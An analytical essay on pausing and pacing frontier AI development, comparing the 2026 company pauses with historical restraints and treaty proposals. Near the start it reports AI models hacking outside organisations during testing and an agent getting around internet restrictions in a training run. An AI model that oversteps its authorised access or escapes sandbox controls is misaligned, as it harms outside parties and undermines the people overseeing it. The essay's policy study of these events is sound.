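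Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. It paused outside hacking tests and its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Anthropic described these measures on 31 August and released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day.

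Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that these were good first steps but ad hoc. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and thought the companies still lacked serious measures to prevent such incidents.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any work in which those models used software tools (IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)). The pause did not cover its less capable models. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, but gave no date. Later that month it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model already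 on the market. It had planned to release Astra to the public in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. It also wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model. Anthropic promised to extend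 the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic says it has used the pause to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei concedes that this will make up part of the lost time (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). Anthropic also held some newer models back from general release, but it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

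Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The criticism is fair, but there is some indirect evidence that the delay is real. In October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The announcement on 30 November was therefore only partly new.

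Anthropic introduced a waiting period as well. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The rule is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then speed up the next round. If a new model would let researchers work *r* times as fast as the old one, waiting *w* days puts them behind by

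*w*(1 − 1/*r*) days.

A 14-day wait would delay the company by only about 1.3 days if the new model speeds up research by 10%, but by seven days if it doubles the speed. The rule therefore slows development most when a new model is a large advance, which is when people most need time to examine it. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would cause a delay of 30 to 45 days for a model that doubles the speed. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter voluntary wait to pressure from competitors and investors. Research on alignment and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects count.

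### Statements, an accord and a dialogue

A company that decides on its own to slow down cannot tell whether its competitors are doing the same. In June 2026, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that if AI systems could fully build their own successors, people might be more likely to lose control of them. Scientific American reports that the company wanted laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case that began to happen. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival was sure to refuse.

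In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that called for more coordination on the speed of development. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it, but it could not commit any company to slow down.

Amodei took up the idea in his September essay. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. METR began work at Anthropic in October. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes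 in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

The governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's development and keep it out of AI governance. Later in September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, but neither government committed to slowing down.

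On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. These measures could reveal that a company is taking risks, but they do not limit how fast it develops new models.

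OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Anthropic announced its delay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

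To set these thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th word in a text of *N* words, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*).

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower. But the score depends on the text and on how a model divides it into pieces, so companies' scores are hard to compare. It also does not measure the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. The Diario TI article *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI calculates its own scores with internal code that outsiders cannot check. The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the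 rules.

Neither company proposes to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI offers great benefits, and because he thinks people can build it safely. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is large enough to make the first reason weak. He also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined it. An answer would separate the practical objection that others would carry on from the belief that continuing is safe enough. Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that belief in the essay.

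Outsiders have imposed little restraint on these companies. A US order in June 2026 cut foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but Anthropic had already built them, so the order was at most a weak restraint on development.

### Did the frontier slow down?

OpenAI copied Anthropic's oversight within days by agreeing to admit evaluators, but no company is known to have held back a model because a competitor had paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, days after OpenAI stopped training its best models. Google restricted access to the model at first. Both companies had probably planned these launches long before, so the dates do not show that either took advantage of a rival's pause.

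Independent measurements show no slowdown up to early September. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose by 17 points between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 a year. The longer pauses came after that, and the index might not show their effect. At 14 points a year, a two-week pause would reduce the gain by about half a point and a six-week pause by about 1.6, and a single new model can easily raise the best score by more than that.

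Progress at Anthropic was also speeding up. METR reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of this to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate, even if six weeks of it were completely lost. The six-week delay probably reduced the acceleration only slightly.

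The delay could still affect Anthropic's competitive position. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a Chinese developer trailed by seven months and kept working at the same speed, a six-week delay would close about a fifth of the gap. A company facing that loss has good reason to want its competitors to slow down too.

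### Who gains from a slowdown?

Critics suspect that the companies calling for restraint would profit from it. The blog post on Anthropic's call for a possible pause says a pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, because that income would continue. Mandatory tests and audits would also burden a small newcomer more than a large company. The November essay came eleven days after Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record, and the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay was published. Tech Trenches cautions that some funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining major stock indexes, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

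Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it seeks rules that protect it from competition. He replies that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for safety. OpenAI says it wants many competitors rather than a single winner, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). OpenAI has also promised to publish its perplexity scores, which competitors could use. These sacrifices are weak evidence of motive because the companies estimated them themselves.

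The rules that Amodei proposes are better evidence of whether AI companies want regulation to protect them from competition. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government in most areas, and does not want compliance with regulation to shield companies from lawsuits. A company that sought only protection from competition would probably ask for the opposite on both points. A limit on the most capable models would also bind Anthropic and OpenAI first and give others time to catch up. The charge of self-interest is more convincing for tests and audits that cost small companies as much as large ones. The break-ins of 2026 happened whether or not the companies gain commercially from regulation, and several of the victims were outside organisations.

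### Rating

| Restraint | Coverage | Duration | Leakage | Counterfactual delay | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release of GPT-2, 2019 | One company | Nine months | A replica within months | About six months for public access | Moderate for release, weak for development |
| Call for a six-month pause, 2023 | None | Never took effect | Not applicable | None | Weak |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023–26 | One company | Over two years | None known | None shown | Weak |
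| Limited release of Mythos, 2026 | One company | About four months, by Amodei's account | None known | Up to four months for general access | Moderate for release, weak for development |
| OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | One company | Two weeks in August, then open-ended from September | Rivals kept releasing models | Weeks or more for its own models, none shown for the frontier | Weak so far |
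| Anthropic's delay and waiting period, 2026 | One company | At least six weeks, and 14 days per model | Smaller-scale research continued | Self-reported for one training run | Weak so far |
| White House accord and US–China dialogue, 2026 | Six companies and two governments | Since September 2026 | No limit on speed to break | None | Weak |

The two moderate ratings are for limits on who could use a finished model. Delaying general release in this way is easier to demonstrate because other people can test the model or build a copy in the meantime. A delay in training leaves much less public evidence. Anthropic's training delay could earn a higher rating if the company's evaluators confirm when pretraining begins and its next model is correspondingly late, but as of early December 2026 it was too soon to judge either.

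## What made restraint hold, and whether advanced AI meets the conditions

Most earlier restraints did somewhat better than the AI pauses of 2026, and two did much better. Several of the nine cases include more than one restraint, so the last column often gives more than one rating.

| Case | Kind | Coverage | Duration | Leakage | Counterfactual delay | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, from 1969 | Unilateral, then coordinated | One superpower, then most states | Since 1969 | Small CIA stock, vast Soviet programme | Lasting so far for American engineered weapons, none shown for Soviet ones | Moderate for the renunciation, weak for the treaty's first two decades |
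| Nuclear power and geoengineering | Imposed | National for reactors, universities for geoengineering | Over four decades for American reactors, over one for experiments | Almost none for reactors, tiny balloon releases | Probably decades for some reactors, real for experiments, none shown for deployment | Moderate, but weak on deploying geoengineering |
| Fission secrecy, 1939–42 | Coordinated | Most Western laboratories but not Paris, later only American ones | Weeks, then about two years | One key paper, then spies | None shown | Weak |
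| Moratoria in biology, from 1974 | Mostly coordinated, some imposed | From nearly every capable laboratory to federal money only | Seven months to decades | A few known breaches | Months for recombinant DNA, probably years for edited births, none shown for mirror bacteria | Strong for the 1974–75 pause, moderate for later limits, weak so far for mirror bacteria |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals, from 1978 | Unilateral, then coordinated | Every country | No end date | Small, apart from exempted ingredients | Near-total phase-out of chemicals in growing use | Strong for the treaty, moderate for the American aerosol ban |
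| Baruch Plan and nuclear test bans | Coordinated | None for the plan, most nuclear powers for the bans | From under three years to over six decades | Testing moved underground, then to simulations | None for the plan, up to three years for tests in 1958–61, probably long for recent designs | Moderate for the moratorium, the comprehensive ban and the cut in fallout, weak for the rest |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | All three kinds | Nearly every state, with important exceptions | Months for sabotage, decades for the treaty | Secret programmes in several states | Probably decades for some states, disputed for attacks | Moderate for the treaty, pressure on allies and disarmament, weak for attacks and the 2015 Iran agreement |
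| Export controls | Imposed | Most Western suppliers | Four decades for CoCom, since 2022 for AI chips | Heavy theft, smuggling and redesign | Probably years for the largest computers, unmeasured for AI models | Moderate for the most powerful computing, weak for encryption and, so far, AI models |
| AI pauses, 2019–26 | Mostly unilateral | Usually one company | Mostly weeks or months | Rivals kept working | Months for public access, none shown for the frontier | Moderate for release, weak for development |

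Only the recombinant DNA pause of 1974–75 and the Montreal Protocol rate as strong. Both were coordinated, partly because restraint rates as strong only if it binds nearly every capable actor, which one state or company can rarely achieve alone. But coordination is not enough, since the physicists' pact of 1939 was also coordinated and collapsed within weeks.

### Six possible conditions

Six conditions might explain why some restraints held, though each has an exception among the nine cases. Advanced AI clearly meets only one of these conditions, dependence on a few suppliers.

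Restraint is easier when actors gain little by refusing to join it. A country that kept its CFCs got cheaper refrigerators, and a laboratory that broke the 1974 pause would have gained a few months' lead but risked its reputation. South Korea and Taiwan are exceptions, since both had much to gain from a bomb but gave up their weapons programs because they depended on American protection. AI does not meet this condition, because companies and governments expect a lead to be very valuable. Amodei considers even a six-week lead substantial.

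*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that this expectation is wrong about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A race to build it could start a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or give a few people power over their own country. The paper therefore models the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In its example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But if racing alone were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did.

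The argument therefore works only if governments believe the dangers are real, and even that may not be enough. The paper describes a hypothetical case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but goes ahead because it sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not.

Having a usable substitute made it easier to restrict CFCs. Biologists in 1974 had no other way to do the experiments they postponed, but they waited anyway, probably because the wait was short. Advanced AI only partly meets the condition of having a substitute, because narrow systems can replace a general one for some tasks but not for most intellectual work.

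Iraq and Syria could not easily replace their bombed reactors because they depended on a few suppliers. Restraint has also held without concentrated supply, since births from edited embryos have remained rare although CRISPR is cheap and widely available. AI does have concentrated supply, because only a handful of firms can make the best chips and the machines that print them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international cooperation might not be necessary if the United States kept its lead through strong export controls and very strong protection of model weights. The US government could then control the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a while. The country is far from that position, because it has approved large sales of advanced chips to China and leads Chinese models by only months.

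Governments banned atmospheric nuclear tests before underground ones because they could detect atmospheric tests from abroad. But detecting a violation does not always stop it. Iran exceeded the limits of the 2015 nuclear agreement while inspectors were still visiting. AI only partly meets the condition that violations be detectable. A large data centre is hard to hide, but AI Impacts notes that one training an AI model may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, while nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour in advance. Researchers are learning to reverse-engineer AI models, but their results do not yet convince all their colleagues, let alone a rival government.

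Visible harm turned many voters against nuclear power, but the Baruch Plan failed within months even though it followed the destruction of two cities. AI has caused some visible harm. In 2026, models broke into several organisations, and the companies responsible paused part of their work. A worse incident might produce a stronger reaction, but not necessarily a useful one. AI Impacts points out that Chernobyl was a good argument for designing reactors responsibly, yet much of the public took it as a reason to abolish them. People still cite such disasters decades later, but AI Impacts cannot tell how much they cause opposition and how much they merely give opponents a memorable example.

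In 1974, biologists found it easier to keep to their pause because they had a credible route to resuming: they knew that a conference would soon discuss how to restart. The CFC phase-out held without such a route because it was meant to be permanent. AI developers mostly lack one. OpenAI set no date for ending its September pause, and Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it is ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that, ideally, developers might proceed once an international body had approved a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. But the paper considers the field's understanding of safety too undeveloped for that, so it uses limits on training compute as a stand-in, which set a stopping point without establishing what would justify going further.

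### When inspections reveal too much

Rivals often fail to agree on a limit even when both would benefit from it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse unrestricted inspections because inspectors might also learn how to defeat the state they are inspecting. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because such inspections could remove that fear.

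Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Monitoring must be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the requirement is

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, *G* is the gain if it does, and *k* is the cost of the round. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance. A side that cheats loses this reward if the arming succeeds and becomes known, or if it fails and monitoring detects the attempt, which happens with probability *τ*.

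Suppose, with invented figures, that *λ* is 0.1, *S* is 10, *k* is 1 and *G*, the value of the weapon, is 50. Monitoring must then catch at least a third of failed attempts. If *G* is 100 instead, monitoring must catch at least 89% of them.

The inspected state limits how much monitoring it will accept, because beyond some point its rival would learn enough to profit from breaking the deal and attacking. If that limit were 50%, the two sides could agree to ban the less valuable weapon but not the more valuable one. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, there would be no limit, and an agreement would be possible however tempting the weapon was.

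Iraq after 1991 partly supports this theory. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the office responsible for hiding his weapons programmes also protected his life. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if openness had not threatened Saddam's safety, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. Their conclusion is doubtful because the United States invaded even though inspectors had returned months earlier and found no revived nuclear programme.

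Agreements between great powers are better evidence. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections, because such ships took years to build and spies could easily see them. Britain refused inspections of its land and air forces, partly to hide how far its stocks of war material had fallen. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept the same inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles solved this with more limited visits and a sensor at a missile factory. The sensor could show whether a missile leaving the factory was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

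AI inspections would also risk exposing sensitive information. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that inspectors sent to confirm how much compute a data centre has might learn about its security systems. Developing the inspection methods could itself uncover properties of AI models that help a rival.

Coe and Vaynman identify three things that make agreement easier: inspection by a trusted third party, better detection from outside, and open societies. The United States and China would struggle to agree on a third party, and China is not an open society. Detection from outside is more promising. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activity could all reveal a large project. But these signs would not show what the project was training. Checking that would require an AI equivalent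 of the missile sensor, such as a device that reports how much compute went into a model without revealing the model.

### Telling military from civilian uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why this conflict is worse for some technologies. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to examine them more closely. If armed forces and businesses use the technology widely, close inspection exposes more secrets.

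| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Agreement easiest, as with long-range missiles since the 1970s | Agreement possible with limited inspections or none, as with warships |
| Military use hard to recognise | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear material | Agreement very unlikely, as with drones and cyber weapons |

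Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapon technologies and 29 episodes of arms control. Their best evidence comes from technologies that changed over time. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections, because American officials were confident they could recognise an armed satellite. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and soldiers and businesses relied on satellites for many more purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted to list the American Space Shuttle as a banned weapon.

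The evidence is thinner than one might expect from the number of technologies. Only five fall into the least promising group, and one of them, biotechnology, still produced a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe count this case as support for their theory because nobody could verify compliance. The two theories also explain the missile limits of the 1970s differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the missiles' move into underground silos, which looked nothing like civilian launch pads. Both changes happened within a few years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

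Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join the least promising group. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic, rating AI as worse placed for restraint than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on all eight conditions it compares. Some of these ratings are doubtful. The paper describes AI as unobservable software with low barriers to entry, but training the most capable models takes huge data centres full of chips that few firms can make.

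Both works are most convincing about bans on military AI. A limit on training any model above a certain size, by contrast, would apply to armies and banks alike, so inspectors would not have to tell their models apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the years between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles. Such a ban would have been easier to check but might have harmed the civilian economy too much. A general limit on AI would have the same drawback, and checking it could still expose secrets. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only support weapons or improve their performance. AI may be one of these, so their 24 cases are an uncertain guide to it.

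Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what AI they have. An attack is easier to observe than a capability, but other states could respond only after the damage was done. That might be acceptable for a cyberattack, but not for a system that could escape human control.

The prospects also depend on politics. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

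### Norms, deployment and the features AI lacks

AI Impacts drew lessons from nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials. The lesson it thinks most likely to apply to AI is that social norms are powerful, especially when they support enforceable rules. A drug company that defied regulators and infected volunteers would have lost its standing among doctors, which might have hurt it more than a fine. But norms vary between countries. France and Italy, for example, have different attitudes to nuclear reactors. Scientists can spread norms across borders, and they have the most influence while a field is young. AI is well past that stage, and many people have built careers on it.

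Limits on deployment can also slow development, because builders usually learn to make a technology more cheaply as they produce more of it. AI Impacts doubts this would slow dangerous AI as much as it slowed reactors, since developers may be able to improve such systems with little deployment. In 2026, Anthropic kept developing new models while it limited access to Mythos, which supports that doubt.

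AI Impacts also raises a more serious problem. The risk from reactors grows with their number, so preventing half of them removes about half the risk. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, restraint as effective as that on American nuclear power would be inadequate.

Maas lists features that seem to have helped actors hold back on their own: a long and uncertain development path with nothing profitable along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. In 2022 he judged that AI had these features weakly or not at all. Since then, AI companies have sold one generation of models while building the next, and several compete at the frontier. Maas still thinks law could slow AI indirectly, for example by redirecting investment in hardware. Early neural networks, the forerunners of today's models, may have arrived decades late because the hardware and funding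 of the time favoured other approaches.

### Would rapid catch-up undo a pause?

Some people oppose an AI pause because they expect overhang, in which chips keep improving during the pause and developers leap ahead as soon as it ends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The graphs came from a database with 135 entries, mostly on cost and production, and from AI Impacts' own 21 case studies. To count as an example of overhang, a technology had to show a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then a rapid return to the trend driven by better inputs.

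The search found only one partial match, the land speed record. The Second World War stopped record attempts in 1939 but led to jet engines, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. Serious progress resumed in 1963, when a jet-powered car first took the record. Speeds rose rapidly for two years, then stalled again slightly short of the old trend. Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators also surged after slow periods, but the causes lay in the technologies themselves.

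AI Impacts suggests several reasons overhang is rare. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, and investors and skilled workers move elsewhere. An AI pause would also reduce demand for advanced chips, so they would improve more slowly.

These findings are good evidence that rapid catch-up is not inevitable, but weaker evidence that it is unlikely. AI Impacts does not say how many of its graphs contained a pause with an outside cause, and only those graphs could have shown catch-up. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 is a clearer example of overhang than the land speed record, because laboratories kept designing weapons during it and tested much of the backlog of designs soon afterwards.

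How much of a pause survives therefore depends on how much work continues during it. If a pause lasts *w* months and developers can store up a share *f* of the progress they would normally have made, the lasting delay is

*w*(1 − *f*) months.

If better chips and small experiments preserved half of the usual progress during a one-year pause, six months of delay would remain. The other six months of progress would arrive quickly once the pause ended, giving safety researchers less time to study each new model. Catch-up would erase the entire delay only if all of the usual progress had been preserved.

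Short pauses by single companies probably resemble the test moratorium, because the staff and chips stay in place and smaller-scale research goes on. Anthropic already expects to make up part of its six-week delay. A ban lasting several years would disperse people and money, so more of the usual progress would probably be lost. But governments would find such a ban much harder to agree on.

### How much nine cases can prove

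The nine cases are not a random sample. All of them left a public record, and the United States plays a large part in nearly every one. They also overlap, since four of them involve the same Cold War rivalry. The ratings are judgements, and another reader could reasonably set several of them one step higher or lower.

Six conditions can be present or absent in 64 combinations, so nine cases are too few to show which conditions matter most. The Montreal Protocol met most of them, so that case alone cannot show which were essential. The only condition the two strong restraints clearly share is that holding out brought little gain. That is a plausible explanation, but the match could be due to chance. If each condition were independently present in half of all cases, any two cases would have an 82% chance of sharing at least one of the six.

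A few cases are more useful as counterexamples to sweeping claims. South Korea and Taiwan show that a state can give up a powerful weapon it wants, and the failure of the Baruch Plan shows that a catastrophe does not always bring rivals together.

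## Restraint in AGI strategy

A government or company that wants AGI to arrive more safely can hold back alone, agree with rivals to hold back together, force rivals to stop, or try to make protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. Many proposals combine these strategies. For example, Dario Amodei wants companies in democracies to slow down together and wants to keep advanced chips out of China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

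### Holding back alone

A developer that is ahead can spend part of its lead on safety. If it leads by *L* months and stops for *P* months, while its rival slows down by a share *s*, its remaining lead is

*L* − *P*(1 − *s*) months.

For example, a developer with a three-month lead that pauses for 1.5 months keeps 1.5 months of that lead if its rival continues at full speed (*s* = 0) and 2.25 months if its rival works at half speed (*s* = 0.5). The longest it can pause without falling behind is *L*/(1 − *s*), where *L* is its initial lead, which gives three months in the first case and six in the second.

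A rival may slow down without meaning to. Developers who train their models on a leader's output have less to copy when the leader stops improving, so *s* can be above zero even if the rival has not promised to slow down. But *s* can also be negative. If the rival sees a chance to win and works 20% faster, the same pause leaves a lead of only 1.2 months.

A developer considering a pause needs to calculate its remaining lead over each rival separately. If one competitor trails by two months and slows by half during the pause, while another trails by seven months and does not slow, then after a three-month pause the developer leads the first by half a month and the second by four months. The first competitor limits the length of the pause, even though it is more cooperative, because it is closer.

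The best precedent for unilateral restraint is Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. But the United States could still rely on nuclear weapons, whereas a leading AI company that gave up developing better models would have no comparable fallback.

The main objection to pausing alone came from Anthropic in June 2026. It argued that a single laboratory can pause immediately, but that this mostly changes who is in front and could make everyone less safe if the least cautious developers catch up. A country that pauses alone faces the same problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

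How much losing the lead matters to a company depends on what it wants the lead for. Anthropic hopes that competitors will copy its safety practices, and Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that a company can have this influence from second place. But it would lose other advantages, such as being the first to see what a more capable model does.

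The objection is also much weaker against safety rules than against pauses. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that the most discussed American bills would require the largest companies to disclose documents such as the rules they set for their models' behaviour. Disclosure of this kind takes a large company little time, so *P* is close to zero.

### A treaty to stop larger models

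Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably wipe out humanity. Their draft treaty would therefore halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition and form its first executive council.

The treaty would limit the number of operations a developer may use to train a model. Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and larger ones would be illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could lawfully train it again, although people could keep using it and other existing models.

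Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their top speed, they could perform 10²² operations in about 18 days but would need five years for 10²⁴. A small hidden group of chips could therefore pass the 10²² threshold but could not easily reach the 10²⁴ threshold.

Governments would first have to find the chips that companies already own, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because few factories make them. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to data centres. Meanwhile, engineers would try to build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips, and these monitors might later make some inspections unnecessary.

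The compute limit would soon fail without limits on research. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in about four years at the lower rate and in just over one year at the higher rate.

The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes monitoring less reliable. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they can count chips. Barnett thinks it would help that few people are able to advance the frontier, since others would notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret project. But that advantage would largely disappear once AI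 systems could do the research themselves.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, emphasize hardware more. Their "pause button" includes chips with a built-in limit on training and chips that stop working unless the authorities renew their licence. They propose that experts regularly revise the compute threshold and lower it when a new model matches the previous best one with less compute. They concede that some of the hardware is not ready.

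Other proposals would slow development rather than stop it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July report that recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that development takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. This would preserve more of AI's benefits than a halt, but might be harder to negotiate because the parties would have to agree repeatedly on which next step was safe. A ban would need only one ceiling and occasional revisions.

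Nuclear safeguards and the Montreal Protocol offer the best historical support for a treaty. Inspectors already account for uranium and plutonium much as Scher and colleagues want them to account for chips. The parties to the Montreal Protocol started with a modest agreement and later tightened it. Neither precedent covers research, and a treaty that covered chips but not research would gradually lose its effect.

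### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who works at the same institute as Scher, identifies fifteen developments that could make such a treaty impossible even if governments wanted one. He also judges how easily governments could reverse each.

| Reversing it would be | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; new kinds of AI that need far less compute; the creation, release or independent operation of a catastrophically dangerous model |
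| Difficult | Chips too widespread to find; new chip production too dispersed to track; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; public dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Possible | Ways of evading chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal of international inspections; weak enforcement |

Creating a dangerous model matters so much because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterward. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, so a government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained.

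Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a more dangerous successor. Leading companies are openly trying to automate AI research, so by this definition the option may be lost well before any model can cause a catastrophe by itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and nobody can say when that will happen. They still support preparing early, because tracking new chips costs little now, while finding millions of untracked ones later could be impossible.

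### Verification and China

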